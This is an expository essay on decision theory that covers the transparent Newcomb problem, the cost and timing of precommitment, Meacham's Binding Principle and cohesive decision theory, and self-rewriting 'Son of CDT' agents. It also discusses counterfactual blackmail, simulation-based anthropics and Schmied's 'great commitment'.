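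Information can harm an agent even when no predictor has adjusted the stakes to what the agent would do on receiving it, as one has in the transparent Newcomb problem. Meacham retells a baseball example of this, due to Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose. An evidential agent told it will win would rather win $2 than $1, and if told it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2, so it backs the Red Sox either way and expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

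This is a serious problem for EDT but not for CDT. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it is wearing a blindfold, so it would pay nothing for the blindfold.

The remaining argument is from utility, which Yudkowsky and Soares say gives the other two their force. FDT agents almost always find the large box full, while CDT and EDT agents almost always find it empty. They add that even a supporter of CDT or EDT would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one whose textbooks parents would hide from their children.

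The traditional answer is that some situations reward irrationality. Schwarz lists the transparent boxes among cases in which an agent would be better off irrational, along with a prisoner's dilemma between clones, who get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one can invent a reward for any rule. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", on which one picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who enriches exactly the people who follow it. That game would be unfair because it rewards a way of reaching decisions. The predictor with the boxes responds only to the decision, so anyone who will predictably leave the $1,000 gets the million, whatever their reasons.

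This answers the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't show that a person who can already see the million has a reason to leave the $1,000. The parent in the example can hope for a daughter who is disposed to one-box and still believe, as a causal decision theorist, that she throws away $1,000 each time she does it.

### The price of a particular commitment

Someone who rejects all three arguments may still want the $990,010, and can try to get it by committing beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares call reliance on such ad hoc precommitments "inelegant, expensive, and impractical", and the expense can be calculated.

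Binding needn't cost much. The agent could leave $1,001 with a lawyer, who keeps it if the agent takes both boxes when both are full. Taking both would then pay $999,999, a dollar less than taking one, and even a causal agent would leave the $1,000. The deposit comes back in the end, so the real cost is the lawyer's fee and the trouble of arranging it. Call that cost c, and let ε be the chance that the agent ever meets the problem. Binding is worthwhile if

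> ε × $979,010 > c

If binding costs $1, it is worth it only if ε is greater than 1 in 979,010, or slightly more than one in a million. A rational agent won't pay to bind itself for any rarer problem, even if it has foreseen the problem, understands it completely and knows which commitment would be best.

There may be many rare problems. If there were a million different ones with these same stakes, each with a one-in-two-million chance of occurring, committing to all of them would cost $1,000,000 and raise the agent's expected winnings by only $489,505. The agent would therefore be right to decline every commitment. If the problems are independent, it would then have a 39% chance of facing at least one without having committed. A single commitment covering all million problems would be worth buying at any price below $489,505, so even an agent with perfect foresight can have a financial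 reason to make general commitments.

Policy selection isn't free either, since the agent has to work out the best policy. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that solving their equations for a realistic model of the world would be intractable, and they expect real agents only to approximate them. But the agent does this work only if the problem comes up. If the work costs k, its expected cost is ε × k and its expected benefit is ε × $979,010. The ε cancels, so the calculation is worth doing whenever k is less than $979,010, however rare the problem is. An insurance premium has to be paid whether or not the house burns down, and the policy-selecting agent pays nothing until it smells smoke. (This assumes that the predictor can tell in advance that the agent would do the work.)

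### When the chance to commit runs out

Timing is an obstacle as well as money. Someone who learns the rules when the million is already in view understands the problem but can no longer bind themselves.

How long an agent has to commit depends on its decision theory. A causal agent has to commit before the forecast, since committing afterwards can't affect what is in the box. Neal makes the related point that, in the ordinary Newcomb problem, participants must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, because any earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction.

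An evidential agent has longer to commit than a causal agent, because until she sees the boxes, a commitment to one-box is good news about what the predictor has done, even if the predictor made the forecast years ago. Meacham uses this difference to distinguish the two theories. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, a causal agent who can bind herself at any moment of her life still ends up with $1,000, while an evidential agent binds herself just before she sees the boxes and will very probably be rich.

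It is less clear whether a real evidential reasoner would take this opportunity. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* traces the uncertainty to the theory of sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best first move given that prediction. An agent that expects to take both boxes whatever it does now will see no reason to pay a lawyer. It will see one only if it recognises that the deposit will change its later choice, and that this change is evidence that the box is full.

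Meacham also describes an agent who never has such an opportunity, because her initial credences (her degrees of belief) already include what is in the boxes. She never expects one-boxing to make her rich, so Meacham holds that nobody can criticize her by appealing to her own earlier expectations. An updateless theory would do no better for her, because its advice is based on her prior, which would need to leave out the contents of the boxes but already includes them.

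### Choosing a policy with the million in view

Leong concluded from the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma that one should evaluate policies. The transparent Newcomb problem shows that an updateless agent must also do this without conditioning on what it has observed. An agent that sees the million might sincerely ask which policy would be best to have, but if it takes as given that the box is full, it will choose the policy of taking both boxes.

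MacDermott and colleagues show why with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their graphs have separate nodes for the agent's act and its decision rule. The act affects only which boxes the agent takes, while the rule also affects the forecast and, through it, the contents of the large box. Treating the contents as fixed because the agent has observed them blocks the route through the forecast, so the rule then makes no more difference than the act does.

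The table gives the results of the four calculations a causal agent could make, where p is the agent's probability that the large box is full. The two policies compared both take the $1,000 when that box is empty and differ only in what they prescribe when it is full.

| What the agent evaluates | Leave the $1,000 | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, given a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Policies, given a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
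| Acts, ignoring what it has seen | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Policies, ignoring what it has seen | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Only the last calculation favours leaving the money. To act as it would ideally have precommitted to act, the agent has to evaluate its decision rule and also stop conditioning on what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to Soares and Fallenstein's "policy selection".

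Their comparison of six theories also shows that FDT one-boxes here because it is updateless. FDT differs from CDT in being updateless and in treating all copies and forecasts of a decision procedure as depending on that procedure's output. An updateless version of CDT without the second feature also one-boxes, while a version of FDT that conditions on its observations takes both boxes. The second feature matters in other problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where updateless CDT still defects. But nobody can yet say how an agent would discover such dependences by observation and experiment.

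Updateless CDT gets this result only because the graph makes the decision rule a cause of the forecast. Otherwise it would take both boxes, as in the ordinary problem. The agent has to treat its choice as settling what sort of agent it already was. Schwarz's bound automaton never has to do this, because it settled that before the forecast.

### Satan's apple and the Binding Principle

A defender of the standard theories can accept every figure so far and still blame the agent's circumstances. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) develops this defense from puzzles about infinity, including the story of Eve and the endlessly divided apple.

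In their telling, Eve will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces, and Satan asks her to think about one piece at a time. If she is going to take only finitely many of the other pieces, taking this one gets her more apple at no penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, and taking this one still gets her more apple. So she should take this piece, and by the same reasoning every other piece.

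If Eve has to choose all the pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. Taking any given piece is better than leaving it, whatever else she does, but it doesn't follow that she should take them all. It would follow if there were finitely many pieces, because one selection would be best and it would include every piece worth adding. But there are infinitely many pieces, and no selection is best. Any finite selection can be improved by adding one more piece, so Eve should just take a very large finite number.

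If Eve decides piece by piece, the outcome depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can, she might commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, she might announce the same plan, but after a million pieces she will find the next one worth having too. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she is certain that taking it won't influence her later choices, rationality requires her to take it and all the rest, and so to get herself expelled.

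To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each devoted to her interests and in charge of one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do. If the others approve infinitely many pieces, Eve is ruined regardless, and if they don't, she can eat piece 37 without harm. The adviser should therefore approve it, and so should everyone else, so no one has made a mistake. On this view, Eve's inability to bind herself ruins her, and she has not been irrational. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later study of the puzzle, stresses how odd this is, because repeated use of an impeccable form of reasoning leaves Eve as exploitable as someone with circular preferences.

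A binding must be extraordinarily strong to save her. Suppose she resolves to stop, but has an independent one in ten million chance of weakening and taking each later piece. Over infinitely many pieces she is certain to weaken infinitely often, so she loses the Garden as surely as if she had made no resolution.

Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. (Arntzenius and colleagues didn't state the principle, but confirmed to Meacham that it expressed their view.) The principle needs one restriction, which Elga suggested. A rule that told people to maximise expected utility if they could bind themselves, and to minimise it if they couldn't, would give terrible advice only to people who couldn't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the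 rule for that reason.

The principle would answer much of the case against EDT. Evidential agents end up poor in the transparent Newcomb problem, and lose money betting on baseball, only if they can't bind themselves in time. The principle would help CDT less, because a causal agent facing a prediction made before she was born will end up poor however well she can bind herself.

### Complete and partial strategies

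Meacham's account of what it takes to be able to bind oneself makes the difference between complete and incomplete commitment precise. In Meacham's sense, a decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an available act to every possible decision problem, while a *partial strategy* assigns acts to only some of them.

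The decisions an agent might face form a branching tree. To let her bind herself, Meacham adds an extra act for each comprehensive strategy at every branching point. Choosing one of these acts takes her straight to the outcome that following the strategy would have produced. Binding herself to a partial strategy instead removes the acts that conflict with it from the tree, and she still has to decide everything else when she gets there.

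The deposit with the lawyer is a partial strategy that covers a single decision problem, and a list of a hundred such contracts covers a hundred. On any other problem, the agent follows her usual decision theory. In these terms, the argument from missing commitments is that agents who rely on particular commitments only ever adopt partial strategies, and they lose money on problems those strategies don't cover.

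### Meacham's case against the principle

Meacham argues against the Binding Principle by comparing it with another excuse made for CDT. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death will be waiting in whichever city Death has forecast he will choose. A causal agent can't settle on either city, because as soon as he decides on one, he expects Death to be there and prefers the other. Some defenders of CDT reply that the difficulty disappears if he can choose at random. But a man with a coin that Death can't forecast has a 50% chance of survival, where before he had almost none. He is in a different and much better situation, so we can't use his case to judge the advice CDT gives to a man without a coin.

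Meacham's reply that an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem follows the same pattern. Meacham does accept the weaker principle that if *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result doesn't count against any particular rule. That seems right, but it doesn't defend the standard theories if some other rule does avoid the result without binding.

Schwarz isn't persuaded by the comparison. Schwarz has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need a capacity to randomise, and has some sympathy for the idea that they also need a capacity to bind themselves. These views are consistent, but they concern ideal agents and don't settle what a person in the desert without such a capacity should do.

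Meacham fills the gap with the rule that has an agent follow the complete strategy ranked best by her initial probabilities and values. Meacham calls it cohesive decision theory. It gives each comprehensive strategy S the value

> CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w supposing she follows S, and iu(w) is how much she initially values w. In the evidential version, she leaves the $1,000 beside the full box. In Satan's apple, no strategy is best, but the rule permits her to stop after some large number of pieces. Similar proposals by David Gauthier, Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen can require her to stop, but only if she has planned to.

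People often object that an agent should do what is reasonable by her current credences, and that her initial ones are out of date. Meacham finds this hard to turn into a good argument. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes the standard theory. The rule also takes account of what she has learned, because the strategy uses her current credences as input when it assigns an act.

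It is harder to say which credences count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first ones the agent ever had, and prefers "ur-priors", the credences she *ought* to have if she had no evidence. This choice matters a great deal for an agent without foresight. A newborn's first credences presumably don't cover predictors and transparent boxes, while an ur-prior might well cover them. But then the rule relies on a standard the agent may never have had in mind, and she needs some way to work out what it implies.

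Meacham also admits that the rule has counterintuitive consequences. One is leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as a success. Another concerns an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink. Real binding, such as the deposit with the lawyer, has an advantage over acting *as if* bound because it changes what the later self will do. The cohesive rule evaluates each strategy on the assumption that the agent will carry out all of it, which is dangerous for someone who can't rely on herself.

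### Is lack of foresight an inability to bind?

Someone who has never imagined transparent boxes can't sign a contract about them. Meacham's definition seems to support the view that this lack of foresight makes her unable to bind herself, in which case the Binding Principle would excuse everything she loses. Under that definition, an agent can bind herself only if she has a binding act for every comprehensive strategy, and comprehensive strategies cover every decision problem, including those no one has thought of.

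But by that definition, no human has ever been able to bind themselves. The principle would then excuse any loss that unlimited binding could have prevented, so almost no real agent's misfortune could count against the theory that led to it. In discussing randomising, Meacham remarks that omniscience is desirable too, but that this doesn't entitle anyone to ignore a rule's bad results for people who aren't omniscient. The remark fits this case even better, because foresight of every situation is a large part of omniscience.

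The agent who kept its dollar could have bound itself and chose not to, so the principle doesn't apply to it. But it hardly needs an excuse. A householder who declines to insure against meteorites hasn't made a mistake, even if a meteorite later comes through the roof. The only possible complaint is that another decision theory would have given the agent the same protection without a premium. Whether that complaint is fair depends on whether one accepts the updateless agent's reasons for declining the $1,000.

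People can also bind themselves in one way without foreseeing the problems they will face. A person who has never heard of Drescher's boxes could resolve today, by whatever means would really hold them to it, to do in any situation what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. This resolution picks out a comprehensive strategy by description, without listing what it assigns to each problem, much as someone can leave "all my books" to a friend without remembering every title. The person still can't adopt a partial strategy for a problem they can't describe, so lack of foresight rules out only particular commitments.

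If general resolutions count as binding, anyone who knew of them and had the means to keep one could have made one that applied to the transparent boxes without foreseeing that case, so the Binding Principle no longer excuses their loss. If general resolutions don't count, a defender of the principle has to explain why a promise about one pair of boxes is binding but a promise about every such case isn't.

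## A causal agent that rewrites itself after the prediction

A causal agent can make a general resolution too. Suppose an agent that follows CDT has never bound itself to anything, then realises how much it could lose in problems like Newcomb's. It could immediately adopt a rule that covers all such problems, including those it has never heard of. If the agent is a program that can edit its own code, it can make sure that it follows the rule. But it will choose the rule by its effects, as it chooses everything else, and adopting a rule cannot affect what a predictor has already learned about the agent.

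### The rule that CDT recommends

Soares and Fallenstein work out that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself at time t would make itself do, from then on, whatever would have been best, judged by causal effects as of t. The rewritten agent does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t but still does badly in those that began earlier.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft that Yudkowsky and others edited for an online encyclopedia, describes an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m., before Omega makes a forecast at 9. If Omega scanned the agent at 8, the agent at 7 wants its later self to take one box. If Omega scanned it at 6, the agent wants its later self to take both. Omega makes the forecast at 9 in either case, so the agent's preference depends on whether the rewrite could have influenced the information Omega used.

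An agent that rewrites itself once doesn't have to commit case by case. The rewrite covers every problem except those in which the predictor got its information beforehand.

People who work on these theories call the new algorithm "Son of CDT" because CDT produces it as a successor. In Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a causal agent writes the code for a separate agent. This son takes one box if Omega examined the son, but both boxes if Omega examined the parent and worked out what kind of son it would write. If the son writes further agents, they all keep the same cut-off, the moment the original causal agent first wrote code.

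Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday and faces Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. The predictor is right 99% of the time and its prediction accounts for the rewrite, so one-boxing and two-boxing each have the same expected payoff as in the original problem.

| When the predictor studies the agent | What the rewritten agent does | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Takes both boxes | $11,000 |
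| Wednesday morning | Takes only the closed box | $990,000 |

On Tuesday the agent writes a rule with an exception for earlier studies, rather than a simpler rule to take one box regardless of when the predictor studied it. The agent regards the result of Monday's study as fixed, so the exception adds $1,000 however likely the box is to be full. This reasoning applies the ordinary argument for two-boxing a day earlier, to a choice of rules.

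The predictor foresees the exception and usually leaves the box empty because of it. An agent that was going to write the simple rule would have expected $990,000 even after a study on Monday. The causal agent may know this, but it doesn't treat Monday's findings as depending on what it writes on Tuesday. If it did, it would already be a one-boxer and have no need to rewrite itself.

Soares and Fallenstein show the same change of mind with a prisoner's dilemma between copies, in which each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent that can rewrite itself before someone copies it will make itself cooperate. If the copies can rewrite themselves only afterwards, neither will make itself cooperate, because each treats the other's decision as independent of its own. The agent's preferences stay the same, but after the copying it no longer thinks it can influence both decisions.

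The rewrite would also help with counterfactual mugging. If Omega studies the agent after Tuesday, Son of CDT pays when the coin lands tails, provided that the agent didn't yet know the result on Tuesday. This holds even if the coin landed on Monday, because on Tuesday the agent would still have given heads a probability of one half and would have wanted to influence a forecast that Omega had yet to make.

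### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to argue that policy selection does better than CDT. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, known for honesty, gets hold of its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within that time. The researcher hates risk and will deploy the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

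If a causal agent receives a message proving that the virus is in place, it pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and so sends the message. The researcher never contacts an agent that would refuse to pay, so that agent loses nothing.

A policy-selecting agent compares the policies of paying and refusing before taking the message into account. Refusing is better, so it refuses even when it sees the message. Soares and Fallenstein say that it acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. They add that a causal agent designing a successor to face this researcher would also build one that refuses.

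So Son of CDT is safe from a researcher who gets the code after the rewrite. In the variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher steals the original code first. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus, and the researcher takes this chance into account.

A causal agent won't rewrite itself to refuse payment. It reasons that the researcher is consulting a copy of its old self, whose choices are independent of its own. If the copy resolves to refuse, the virus won't come and the agent's own resolution makes no difference. If the copy doesn't, the virus will come and the agent will be better off if it can still pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent convinced that its copy will pay might spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since it expects the rewrite to increase its loss from $100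 million to $150 million.

Selecting policies isn't enough to escape retro blackmail. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an updateless version of CDT refuses in the original case but still pays in this one. The agent also has to treat its own decision and the copy's as one decision, as UDT and FDT do. Soares and Fallenstein sketch an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a proof that some policy would produce it. It starts with the best outcome, losing nothing, finds a proof that refusing leads there, and refuses. They admit that they have no satisfactory general account of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give.

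### Better by what standard?

The blackmail case seems to support Soares and Fallenstein's argument for policy selection by any standard, because with a perfect predictor no real refuser ever faces the virus. Suppose the researcher misjudges 1% of agents. An agent that would pay then loses 0.99 × $100 million = $99 million on average, and a refuser loses 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million. Refusing is still far better when judged before the forecast, but one refuser in a hundred will be hit by the virus and lose $50 million more than it would have by paying.

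The result also depends on which blackmailers the agent's prior contains. Let a be the prior probability of meeting the careful researcher, and b that of meeting a reckless one who deploys the virus without checking whether the agent will pay. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are:

> Pay: 100a + 100b

> Refuse: 150b

Refusing is better only if b is less than 2a. An agent that thought reckless blackmailers more than twice as likely as careful ones would choose to pay, even though it selects policies by the same method as an agent that refuses.

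The argument therefore doesn't need a prior that favours refusing. Under any prior, the chosen policy will score at least as well as any other, because the same probabilities are used to choose the policy and to evaluate it. But if the prior is badly wrong, the agent can do worse than one that updates. An agent that expected only careful researchers would lose $150 million each time if they were all reckless, while an updating agent would lose $100 million.

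An agent that does better than an updating agent may still not do well. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. A person playing against a UDT agent has heard that such agents are excellent predictors, and so writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this, writes 1, and gets one dollar.

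A causal agent must also choose a date from which to judge its policies. If it too compares whole policies on Tuesday, the exception for earlier studies will still come out $1,000 ahead. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give a more extreme example, in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes. CDT's best policy is to take both boxes when judged from any time after the agent's birth, but only one when judged from before its birth by someone who imagines choosing its genes.

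Soares and Fallenstein have good reason to choose the earliest date, because they are asking how to design an agent, and a designer makes decisions before anyone can steal the code. That reason is weaker for an agent that is already running when it learns that someone has a copy of its code. The agent can agree that its designer should have made it differently and still find no causal reason to change now.

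### Causal theorists who accept the inconsistency

Some causal theorists don't see this behavior as a flaw. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gathers its information. He argues that one should commit to one-boxing in the first stage, because that makes the million more likely, but that two-boxing is rational in the second. Son of CDT makes the same division, but Burgess presents it as the solution to the problem.

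The philosopher James Joyce defends a two-boxer named Rachel in a passage that Arbital quotes. Rachel's friend Irene turned down the $1,000 and became rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the kind of person who refuses it. But Joyce says that when she wishes she were like Irene, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." Rachel can therefore regret being the kind of person she is without regretting what she did.

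Arbital responds with an example in which the inconsistency costs the agent money. Before Omega arrives, a causal agent might pay $100 for an armed assistant who will shoot it if it takes the extra $1,000. If it later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it will pay another $100 to do so, even if it believes that Omega foresaw this and left the box empty. Behavioural economists consider it irrational to pay to flip a switch and then pay again to flip it back.

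The comparison isn't quite fair to the causal agent, because the agent could influence the forecast when it hired the assistant but can't when it dismisses them, whereas nothing relevant changes between the two flips of the switch. But the agent could have foreseen that it would want to dismiss the assistant. Its theory also now has two parts, one about how to choose rationally and one about what a rational agent should turn itself into. Arbital prefers a single principle that covers both, but concedes that coherence proves little by itself. Alphabetical decision theory is also coherent, and it recommends itself over causal decision theory because "alphabetical" comes before "causal" in the alphabet.

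The value of the single principle depends on what one expects of a theory of rationality. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* says that Yudkowsky and Soares measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Someone who shares that standard will count the $979,000 that Son of CDT loses after a study on Monday as a defect in CDT, while Joyce's Rachel will call it bad luck.

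### Whether anyone studied the agent early enough

Elias Schmied gives a more practical reply in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. Schmied recommends a general promise to act as one would have wanted to commit oneself to act, and thinks humans face essentially no Son of CDT problem. Almost nobody has had a predictor study them closely enough before they made such a promise for its date to matter. The predictor would have to distinguish people who would later adopt FDT outright from people who would only make the promise, and Schmied finds that hard to imagine because the two are so alike.

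With Newcomb's stakes, however, the predictor doesn't have to be very good at this. An agent that will write the simple rule gives up $1,000 compared with one that will include the exception for earlier studies. Judged from before the study, the simple rule is therefore better if it makes a full box more likely by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Schmied's reply works only if early predictors can't tell the two kinds of agent apart even that well. This seems a safe assumption about strangers. A predictor who knew someone only as a reader of decision theory, for example, would probably make the same forecast for both kinds.

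The assumption that an agent rewrites itself before its predictor studies it is less safe for software. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an artificial agent's programmers know its inner workings intimately, and they imagine programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Such programmers would have had the agent's original code from the beginning, so they would have studied it before any rewrite.

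The date of the rewrite also matters when no one makes a forecast. Son of CDT ignores its similarity to other agents if that similarity arose before the rewrite. Arbital's example is an election, in which one voter's reasoning may closely match that of many others. If they think alike because of a shared upbringing, the similarity predates the rewrite, so Son of CDT will decide whether to vote as if its choice had no bearing on theirs.

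Readers of Schmied's post discussed a larger version of this problem, in which the agents who reason alike live in distant parts of a vast universe. Schmied at first treated it as the one case in which the date matters for humans, but agreed after some questioning that evidential reasoning could handle it without an earlier commitment. That seems right for an evidential agent, although another reader thought that judging from an earlier standpoint could still change what the agent should do. Evidential reasoning doesn't help a causal agent, which gives such correlations no weight unless its own rewrite caused them.

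### An agent that might be the predictor's simulation

If a predictor works by simulating people, a causal agent may not need a commitment, because it can't be sure that it is real, as in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Monday's study was a full simulation of Wednesday's scene. If the agent is the simulated one, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. With equal credence in each, Cooper and colleagues calculate that one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Any credence above about 0.1% in being the simulation would be enough to favor one-boxing, as long as the simulated agent cares about the real one's winnings.

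The same doubt would protect a causal agent from blackmail, no matter when the researcher got its code. Suppose an agent that expects to pay sees the researcher's message and thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or part of the forecast. If it is real, refusing costs an extra $50 million. If it is part of the forecast, refusing prevents the attack and saves the $100 million that the real agent would have paid. On average, refusing is better by $25 million.

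Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. They consider an agent that can randomise, in a world containing things, such as predictors or twins, whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They call a policy compatible with CDT if an agent that expects to follow it judges, by causal reasoning, that no other act would do better. They then ask whether the ex ante optimal policy, meaning the best one by an evidential standard, is always compatible with CDT.

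The agent's credence in being in a given position is proportional to the expected number of agents in that position, a rule called generalised thirding. For example, if a predictor simulates the agent only when a coin lands tails, there are three equally likely positions: the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails and the simulation. The agent therefore assigns a probability of one third to being the simulation. The results Cooper and colleagues can prove vary with the mathematical form of the link between the agent's policy and the behaviour that depends on it.

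| Form of the link | What follows |
|---|---|
| A polynomial that has, in some form, no negative coefficients | A fixed number of simulations reproduces the link exactly, and the optimal policy is compatible with CDT |
| Any continuous function | Simulations can approximate the link as closely as one likes, and some compatible policies of the approximations approach the optimal ones |
| Any differentiable function | The optimal policy is compatible with CDT, even without a model that contains simulations |

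All of these results assume that, once their policies are fixed, the agent and its counterparts randomise independently each time they act. Cooper and colleagues show that the results need this assumption. They also prove that the approach fails for some discontinuous links. (A predictor that rewards only agents with no chance of two-boxing would create a discontinuous link.) In at least one such problem, the only optimal policy is incompatible with CDT under every reasonable theory of what the agent should believe about where it is. A theory counts as reasonable here if it has the agent assign some probability to being each exact copy that may exist, and none to being in a position that has no chance of arising.

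Even where the results hold, they show only that CDT *permits* the optimal policy. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. How often Theodora cooperates depends on how often Dorothea does. Three policies for Dorothea are compatible with CDT. Cooperating about 88% of the time is the best policy she could have, with an expected payoff of about 2.19. Always defecting gives her about 2.08. Cooperating about 36% of the time gives her about 1.68, the worst result of any policy open to her, yet if she expects to follow it, her causal reasoning gives her no reason to change.

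The agent must also be willing to believe that it might be the prediction itself. This is reasonable to wonder if the predictor ran a detailed simulation, but odd if the predictor used only a questionnaire and a page of notes on Monday. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with such a forecast, because something counts as the agent if it behaves like the agent, and an accurate forecast matches the agent's behaviour. A causal agent that accepts this can one-box without ever having made a commitment, but one that is sure it isn't the forecast will take both boxes.

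## One general promise, tested on the Bomb case

Schmied recommends promising to do, in any situation, whatever it would have been good to have promised to do. Schmied proposed this general promise on 8 July 2026 as part of a "commitment theory", and named it the "great commitment". Schmied claims that anyone who makes it will act like a follower of FDT without having to accept FDT's view of what is rational.

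The proposal starts from blackmail. Omega could demand $100 for keeping an embarrassing secret, but making a threat costs it a little, so it does so only if it predicts that the person will pay. Schmied says everyone agrees that someone who could force their later self to refuse should do so. Having committed oneself would help in many other situations too, so Schmied proposes committing now to all good actions at once. Schmied leaves the exact meaning of "good" for later, counts to three and asks readers to make the promise on the spot.

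In Schmied's telling of Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller has made the great commitment and now stands at the cash machine. They want to keep the $1,000, and they still think paying is irrational. They pay anyway because they would have wanted to commit to paying, and they are thankful that they made the promise before going into the desert. An updateless agent would pay without any promise, but under commitment theory, a hitchhiker who never made one has no reason to pay.

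On this account, decision theory is the study of which choices are rational, and commitment theory is the study of how people should make their later selves act irrationally. Schmied doesn't prefer this framing, and writes in a footnote that it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics, and that LessWrong's usual way of thinking is closer to correct. In the comments, Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a theory on which one always does what is rational. Schmied replied that the framing was meant for one-to-one conversations, but admitted to not having had any yet.

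The promise is supposed to cover situations that nobody foresaw. Schmied contrasts it with collecting good rules and dispositions, which fail in unforeseen cases. Someone who has made the great commitment works out in each new situation which commitment would have been best.

### What "good to have promised" leaves open

Schmied calls the promise tautologically good, because it must be good to commit to actions that it would have been good to commit to. But whether committing to an action is good depends on when one does it. Suppose someone in counterfactual mugging first hears about the great commitment after seeing tails. Promising to pay would have been good before the coin flip, but if they make the promise now and keep it, they lose $100 and, as far as they know, gain nothing. A promise to act on commitments one should have made earlier can therefore be a bad one to make.

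A narrower promise, to do whatever it would be good to commit to as of today, comes much closer to being good by definition. But it lets this person keep their $100, and a causal agent who made it would become Son of CDT, which makes an exception for forecasts made before the promise. To match FDT, the promise must also cover commitments that would have been good to make before today. Schmied replies that nobody has predicted humans accurately enough for this to matter, but that doesn't help with someone who has already seen the coin.

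The promise also relies on a prior, since whether it is good to refuse blackmailers depends on how many of them are reckless. In a 2018 review of FDT, Schwarz imagines someone who offers causal agents great options and gives followers of FDT a choice between bad and worse. An engineer in that world would be wise not to build an FDT agent, and a similar persecutor could target people who had made the great commitment. Another of Schwarz's cases, Newcomb's Revenge, punishes one-boxers more subtly. Such persecutors are probably rare, but that is a belief about the world and doesn't follow from the meaning of "good".

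The result of a promise also depends on what other people have promised. In a $10 ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. One reader of Schmied's post asked, half joking, whether they had just committed themselves to always saying $9 in this game. If the proposer has promised to keep $9 and the other player has promised to reject anything less than $9, neither gets anything.

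Schmied accepts that the promise needs an account of what would have been different if one had promised something else. This is the hardest thing to supply, and Schmied leaves it to decision theory. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that FDT doesn't have such an account either. In his example, Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English two, and a predictor looks only at nationality. This predictor will beat chance without running anything like the chooser's decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing was much of the motive for FDT. Several readers replied that two-boxing is right here, because the decision can't change the chooser's nationality. They seem to be correct, and a promise to one-box would be worthless against this predictor.

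MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two devices run the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes something different from ours if the foreigners read the sign as we do, but the same thing if they use it to mark positive numbers. The LessWrong user Heighn replies in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) that both calculators depend on the same underlying function, however people read the display. This handles the example but gives no general test for when a forecast depends on a decision.

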